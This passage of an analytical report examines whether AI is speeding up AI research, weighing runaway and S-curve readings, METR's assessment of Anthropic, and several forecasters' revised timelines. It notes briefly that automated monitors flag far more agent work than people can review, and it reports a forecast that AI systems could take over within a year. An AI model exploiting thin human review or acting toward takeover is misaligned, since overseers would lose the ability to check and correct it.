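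Supervision may also become a bottleneck. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. Each week, an automatic monitor flagged about 100,000 records of their work for review, and people read about 50 of them. If those checks are not enough, the company will have to slow its agents down or rely on other AI systems to watch them.

### Why a runaway and a sigmoid look the same here

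Three explanations would fit a year of unusually fast progress. Anthropic might have made a single leap and then returned to its old pace. Its pace might have doubled once and then held steady. Or the pace might still be rising because each model speeds up work on the next.

Judging by the public models alone, it was reasonable to think that progress leapt once at Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz calls this "a valid claim". The unreleased models count against it because their scores keep rising at the faster rate. This is METR's most important contribution to the debate about the shape of progress, but it cannot distinguish a one-time doubling of the pace from an accelerating loop. Globaia reports that Norman, Landes and Waterman of the publication Scheme make the same point. They also consider a case in which a single larger training run produced much of the jump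 and the true speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

METR fitted a line with one bend, assuming one constant pace before October 2025 and another after it. To detect a pace that was still rising, METR would have to split the second period and compare its halves. Each half would have half as many models over half as long, which would make the margin of error about 2.8 times as wide. If the pace had been 1.7 times the earlier pace in the first six months and 2.1 times in the next six, the difference would be too small to distinguish from noise.

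An S-curve could produce the same doubling. On a logistic curve, the slope is proportional to *f* × (1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of the climb already complete. When *f* goes from 15% to 50%, this product rises from about 0.13 to 0.25, so the slope nearly doubles. Progress would slow from then on. Anthropic lists an S-curve among possible futures but thinks it unlikely because "we have not yet seen that curve bend", although no bend would be expected before the midpoint.

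The mechanism that staff describe is consistent with both a runaway and an S-curve. If people used to skip promising experiments because each took two days to set up, AI has given researchers a backlog to work through, and they would make unusually fast progress until they ran out of neglected ideas. But if each new model also suggests better experiments, the supply keeps growing and progress can keep accelerating. During the first year, interviews, the rise in the number of experiments and index scores would look much the same in both cases.

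Spending and code counts would rise in either a runaway or an S-curve, and the share of work that Claude leads can't exceed 100%, so it must level off even in a runaway. Company revenue has the opposite problem, because its growth can speed up without a runaway. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds up the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google and finds that the total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and growth in the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. This would have happened even if neither company's growth had accelerated.

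### Interests and missing evidence

Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited Anthropic's figures on code, and that the company published them days after filing to go public. Investors may pay more for a company whose products seem to be improving themselves. But Anthropic also has reasons to keep its estimates low, since a high enough figure would trigger commitments under its own safety policy and add to calls for regulation. The gap between its private and public reports in August fits a motive to keep estimates low better than a motive to impress investors, though ordinary caution could also explain it. OpenAI also has an interest in showing progress, because it has set a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

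METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided which non-public evidence readers could see and redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR was free to say that this evidence had been redacted, and its assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Before METR had reached any conclusions, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

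The company said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The commercial reason is credible, because a record of which methods sped up research would be valuable to any competitor. But the evidence most useful to competitors is also the evidence outsiders need, and METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the full report from the company.

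OpenAI says the law should require leading companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic asks for regular publication, outside verification and shared definitions. Shared definitions would help a great deal, because hardly any of the two companies' figures can now be compared. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain equipment, and reports how long agents run. Anthropic reports lines of code and who leads each task.

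Companies could also publish how researchers divide their time, and what share of the research budget goes to computing rather than pay. If AI were replacing research labour, both should change as people moved from carrying out experiments to choosing and checking them. Neither measure would be enough alone. Whitfill and Wu's study showed that a shift in spending towards computing could have more than one explanation, and time records would help distinguish between them.

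## Forecasts and expert judgement

More data from the companies might not settle the argument, because well-informed people can make opposite forecasts from the same records. This happened at a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held over a day and a half in July 2025. Researchers, forecasters and policy experts from AI companies, government, universities and civil society discussed how far AI could take over AI research. They included Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts a runaway, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who doubts that one is near. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that this justifies preparing now, but disagreed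 widely about how likely it is.

### Four pictures of automation

The participants often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would unfold. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- Explosion: AI takes over more and more of the research, and progress is so fast that each bottleneck soon gives way. The gain over research by people alone rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold.
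- Fizzle: AI takes over just as much of the work, but its discoveries are too small to drive further ones, and capabilities level off early.
- Amdahl's law: AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but it can't devise whole research programmes or operate data centres, so progress stays at a pace people can manage.
- Expanding pie: researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

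An explosion and a fizzle would both begin with AI doing a growing share of the work, so we can't use Anthropic's ratings, in which Claude led 26% of the work by August 2026, to distinguish them. Which one follows depends on the returns to research effort. Amdahl's law describes people being left with old work, while the expanding pie describes them taking on new work. Anthropic's records contain some of each, since choosing among ideas has always been part of research but supervising 30,000 agents at once is a new job.

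Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, or slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short in some important areas. Both groups could explain away contrary evidence. In 2025, for example, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Some participants might attribute this to a lack of general intelligence, and others to a fault in the surrounding software that would soon be fixed. A rising share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous. Automating some tasks could speed up the automation of the rest, or the tasks automated so far could be unusually easy to describe and check, in which case AI will soon run out of such tasks.

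Even people who expect AI to automate AI research disagree about how it would affect other fields. Some participants found it obvious that such a system would also succeed at most other work. Others thought that each new field would require its own costly data and slow trial and error, which would delay the effects and give governments some time to respond.

### The indicators the workshop proposed

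Toner and colleagues suggest tracking general abilities that automated research would need, such as handling vague instructions and learning new skills on the job. They also arrange the tasks of AI research on a ladder with four rungs: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no tests for the top two. Because full automation requires all four, clear evidence about the top rung may arrive only shortly before full automation. They therefore suggest watching how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next.

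Researchers have since tested models' research taste. The models proposed many sound ideas but were poor at ranking them. Researchers have still hardly measured how well models handle strategy.

Other indicators would come from inside the companies. If a company devoted more of its computing power to experiments designed by AI, that would show that its leaders trusted AI's research taste. If it kept its best models to itself for longer, it might be getting more value from using them in research than from selling access to customers. If researchers kept having to take on new kinds of task, that would support the expanding pie view. Toner and colleagues thought that measurements of the pace of progress and researchers' own impressions were among the most valuable indicators, and that both were already feasible to collect. METR used both in its assessment of Anthropic.

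### Two forecasts for the end of 2028

In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He didn't expect this in 2026, but thought a small-scale demonstration might come within a year or two. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as expecting that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further".

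Clark bases his reasoning mostly on public tests. On SWE-bench, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On CORE-Bench, where an AI must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data, the best score rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. Clark accepts that every test has its own flaws and relies on the combined trend. But combining the tests does not remove a flaw that most of them share, which is that they measure work a program can check.

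Clark also listed evidence against his own forecast. One weak sign was that no more impressive example of machine creativity had replaced the famously original move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. The proofs of autumn 2026 have removed that doubt, at least for mathematics.

Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, has been more cautious about the same date. In Redwood's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he thought full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough large enough to break existing trends. In 2026 he raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, as he explains in Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He warned that his guesses were unstable.

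Greenblatt's larger change concerned software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of such projects, even when they would take a person years. He and Clark therefore agree that AI is extremely good at engineering that is easy to check. Clark's higher figure makes sense if building a successor mostly takes that skill, and Greenblatt's lower one makes sense if the rest of research is much harder to automate. Clark also sets a lower bar, because he counts an AI that lacks much originality and improves itself slowly. His 60% is a forecast of automation, and progress could still peter out after that.

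### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known forecast of a runaway is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts even when it was published, so a slower pace would not by itself show that those forecasts were wrong.

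Their later forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. An important reason was that they now expected AI to speed up research less before automation was complete. About three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

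In August 2026 the team compared the scenario with events and judged that the world was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had correctly predicted the spread of automated coding in early 2026 and was roughly right about how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones. It had wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by August, and it had overestimated how much public concern about AI would grow. The team also estimated that AI was speeding up research much less than the scenario had predicted.

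That last judgement did not hold through the autumn. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, which put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

### The revisions of November 2026

All the team's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his median became at least a year earlier in under three months. The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will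 arrive before 2028.

They reached the new date by several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in automation that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
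| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are far from independent, because they rely heavily on one company's figures and on METR's estimate of how fast that company is progressing. If the estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early. The full model also gave later dates when the team required its runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

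The size of the change also deserves some suspicion. In August, even the most aggressive version of the team's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Suppose an estimate like METR's is ten times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it isn't. Someone who fully trusted the model should then raise the 4% to about 30%, which still leaves a speed-up that large less likely than not. Lifland and colleagues treat it as the most likely reading, so they have in effect decided that their model was wrong. They may be right, but they couldn't establish where the model had failed, and they published quickly because they considered the subject urgent.

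Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Cotra called METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. By 19 November, Croxton (2026) had reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article in the defence publication Defense One, that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

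Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. In a 2018 essay, Christiano argued for a continuous take-off. The two views are compatible, since a continuous process can still be fast, but few people who found the essay reassuring would have expected this forecast from him.

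Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He also thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

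The main forecasts concern different events, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI able to build its successor alone, by the end of 2028 | – | 60% or more (May 2026) |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research, by the end of 2028 | About 15% | Just under 30% (2026) |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Median of late 2029 | Median of mid-2028 (early 2026) |
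| Kokotajlo, with Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | – | Under 50% (November 2026) |

### Anthropic's three futures

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes three possible futures without giving probabilities. In one, progress stalls on an S-curve. Scaling might stop bringing gains, or more computing power and data might be unable to produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Shortages of chips or electricity could also stall progress. Anthropic would still expect large changes as people put existing models to use, with companies of 100 people increasingly doing the work of 1,000.

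In another future, efficiency gains compound while people continue to choose research directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, although any work that hadn't sped up would limit the overall pace. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to this future. In the last future, full recursive self-improvement, AI systems design their successors, computing power largely sets the pace, and people mostly supervise and check. Even then, Anthropic expects much of ordinary life to change more slowly, since finding out what a drug does over decades would still take decades, however intelligent the AI.

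Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure, including success on open-ended tasks, has kept improving along the same curve. This is weak evidence against a later bend, as the arithmetic of S-curves shows. It also leaves out research judgement, the ability that matters most here. Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, and the company's only direct measure of research judgement is the small test on moments when a researcher had gone astray. Poor judgement could therefore cause a stall without any warning in the other measurements.

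Anthropic also argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste, because people would set the direction, a small share of the work, while Claude did the rest. This argument supports a large speed-up better than it supports compounding. Under Amdahl's law, once Claude does everything else instantly, a better Claude would not speed up research further unless it took over some of the direction-setting or helped people do it faster.

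### People who expect slower progress

Toner and colleagues cite *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, as their example of the slower view. They also adapted their diagrams of Amdahl's law and the expanding pie from Kapoor's work. The expanding pie allows very rapid progress, so someone can reject the runaway and still accept that AI speeds up research. After the workshop, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with Kokotajlo and others on where the two camps agree.

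Kapoor has since helped test the slower view directly in the shadow evaluations, where agents did the engineering well but abandoned promising ideas too soon. These results support the view more firmly than a general expectation of bottlenecks would, although the tests covered two research questions and used older models. Lambert expects friction to prevent a runaway, and Naam calculates that the loop is several times too weak to sustain itself. These arguments concern different limits, and a new model could overcome one limit without affecting the others.

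Sceptics, too, often disagree about what counts as a refutation. METR's finding that progress has doubled at Anthropic is as consistent with the expanding pie and Amdahl's law as with the start of an explosion. It is stronger evidence against the view that AI would have little effect on the pace of research by now.

### How good the forecasters have been

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of events. The groups that underestimated progress most were the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, as did Todd. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and their error was slight. Anyone who expected the leaders' six-month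 predictions to take 6 to 18 months would have done well.

This makes it harder to dismiss the companies' forecasts as marketing. But the predictions Todd scored aren't independent tests, because faster progress than expected would make nearly all of them wrong in the same direction. If progress had slowed in those 18 months, the superforecasters might have been the most accurate.

Individual misses can also look worse than they were. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that the figure would be under about 40 hours. By November the best measured model had reached about a working week, near the top of that range. A good forecaster should see a result that high about one time in five. By Clark's account, she later thought 100 hours was a reasonable expectation, well above the November measurement. Greenblatt's forecast was also too slow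 on one point. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he expected AI to succeed at most day-long engineering tasks by early 2027, but models passed that length about a year sooner on METR's tests, which are tidier than a company's own work.

No one has yet checked a forecast of an intelligence explosion against the outcome, so these records don't show how accurate such forecasts are. Skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to predicting when a feedback loop will sustain itself. The forecasters who have studied that question most closely moved their median forecast by years in one direction and then back within twelve months.

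These forecasters also learn from one another. Greenblatt and Larsen co-wrote the CSET report. In her November essay, Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If five forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.8 (where 1 would mean they always erred together), the average of their forecasts would be about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasts.

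### Interests on several sides

AI companies gain from the belief that their products will soon improve themselves. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who wrote that the big companies were all jumping on the "'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Some sceptics read Anthropic's warnings as a way to draw regulators' attention to the most advanced AI while the company keeps racing to build it.

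People outside the companies also have a stake in the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause, and a forecast of a runaway next year makes a pause more urgent. Researchers known for doubting a runaway have reputations that could suffer if one happened. Such motives are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't show which forecast is wrong, because people with opposing forecasts have them.

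In July 2026 more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter shows that many insiders take the possibility of a runaway seriously, but it is poor evidence of how likely they think one is. The signatories are a self-selected group, and someone who put the chance of a runaway at 10% could support the letter as strongly as someone who put it at 60%.
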